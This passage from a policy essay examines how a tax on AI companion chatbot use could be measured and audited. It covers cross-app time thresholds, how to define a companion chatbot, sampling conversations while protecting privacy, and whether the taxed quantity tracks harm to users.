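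A levy on companion use would be harder to run than the Digital Services Tax, partly because many more companies would have to pay it. Only 18 corporate groups paid that tax in its first year, and five of them paid 90% of it, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the Digital Services Tax* (2022). The tax applies only to groups with more than £500 million of worldwide revenue from the taxed services, far more than Character.AI earns. Even with so few large payers, HMRC hadn't expected six of the 18 to be in scope. Appfigures counted 337 companion apps with revenue in 2025, and the companies behind some of them will be much harder to find.

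Revenue is also easier to audit than time. Each payment is recorded both by the company and by the subscriber or advertiser who made it. The only record of chat time outside the company is usually on the user's phone, and few users would want to send that to a tax office.

### Adding up time across apps

In April 2026, Governor Maura Healey of Massachusetts proposed that social media companies limit users under 18 to two hours a day by default. GBH, a Boston public broadcaster, reported that the limit would apply to cumulative use. A reporter asked how Instagram could know how long a teenager had spent on TikTok. "They know," Healey replied. Sara Cable, a deputy attorney general, said apps could exchange information and that the companies would have to work out the details.

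A levy above a daily threshold would face the same difficulty if it covered a person's total use. Suppose someone uses three companion apps one after another, for 40 minutes each, and the levy starts after 60 minutes. Use of each app is below the threshold, but total use is 60 minutes above it. If the companies share the charge equally, each pays for 20 minutes that it could not have known were taxable. If each company is charged for use of its app after the 60th minute of the total, the first pays nothing, the second pays for 20 minutes and the third for 40.

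Either rule requires someone to recognise the same person on all three apps. If the companies did this themselves, each could learn that a customer was also confiding in a rival's chatbot. It would be safer for the phone to add up the minutes and send the tax office only each company's total, without a name, though this would still miss time spent on a laptop or a second phone. A flat hourly charge doesn't require matching users across apps, because three separate bills for 40 minutes add up to the same amount as one bill for two hours.

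### Which chatbots and conversations to include

Before a tax office can count hours of use, it has to decide which products are companions. JCOTS defines a companion chatbot as one designed and marketed specifically for emotional support or social interaction. Fraser and colleagues focus on whether a product is designed for sustained social interaction, usually through a lasting persona. An official could apply either definition by looking at the product and its adverts, without reading users' chats.

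But neither definition would cover everyone who treats a general assistant as a companion. JCOTS concludes that the distinction between companion and general chatbots isn't meaningful for policy, because general chatbots with similar technology and features can cause the same harms. It cites a Pew survey in which 14% of American adults used chatbots for companionship or emotional support. Fraser and colleagues note that people often begin with practical tasks and become attached later, so asking users their purpose at sign-up would miss them. On Character.AI, too, many more people had companionship conversations than named companionship as their main purpose.

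Taxing only the personal conversations on a general assistant would be difficult because they are a small share of the total. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages. A classifier that caught 90% of those messages and wrongly flagged 5% of the others would label 6.6% of all messages as personal, and about three-quarters of the flagged messages would be about something else.

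The tax office doesn't need a label for every message, however, because it bills the company rather than the user. It could estimate the share of conversations that are personal from a random sample and multiply that share by the company's total hours. If 2% of conversations were personal and human auditors classified them correctly, a sample of 10,000 would put the share between about 1.7% and 2.3%. The bill would be accurate to within about 14%, assuming that personal conversations were the same length as others.

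Someone would still have to read 10,000 conversations, some of them about divorces, illnesses or sex. Asking users for permission would protect their privacy but could bias the sample, because people with the most personal conversations may be the least willing to share them. For a general assistant, the loss of privacy could easily outweigh the benefit of a more precise tax.

Some companion apps may leave no server logs to sample, because the model runs entirely on the user's phone. This is the best design for privacy, but an hourly levy that relied on server logs would exempt it. The law could require such apps to report their total minutes without any text, and auditors could check the reports by buying the app and using it. That check would not work for an open model that someone runs on their own computer. A charge on each app sold would be easier to collect, but it would not discourage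 long use.

### Whether the count tracks the harm

An auditor could confirm that Character.AI's users spent 24 million hours a day on the platform, but not whether any of that use caused harm. Finding out would require a trial that varied people's hours of use, like the one proposed earlier.

Account age is easy to verify but would be a bad tax base. It predicted who benefited most from stopping in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, and an auditor can check it quickly because the company records when each user joined. But a tax on older accounts would give the company a reason to make long-standing users open new ones. That would lower its tax bill without changing users' habits, and those users might lose a companion that remembered them.

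A levy can also weaken the correlation between the taxed quantity and harm, which was the reason for taxing that quantity. Suppose the number of messages predicts harm well today because dependent users send a lot of them. If the company has to pay for each message, it might encourage users to write one long message instead of five short ones. The count would fall, but the time spent and the harm could stay the same.

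A regulator would therefore have to compare the taxed quantity with harm again every few years. It could ask a panel of users to share their usage records and answer questions about loneliness, sleep and time with other people, then recalculate how much of the variation in harm the taxed quantity explained. Users would have less reason to play down their dependence than if the survey were the tax base, because no company's tax bill would be based directly on their answers.
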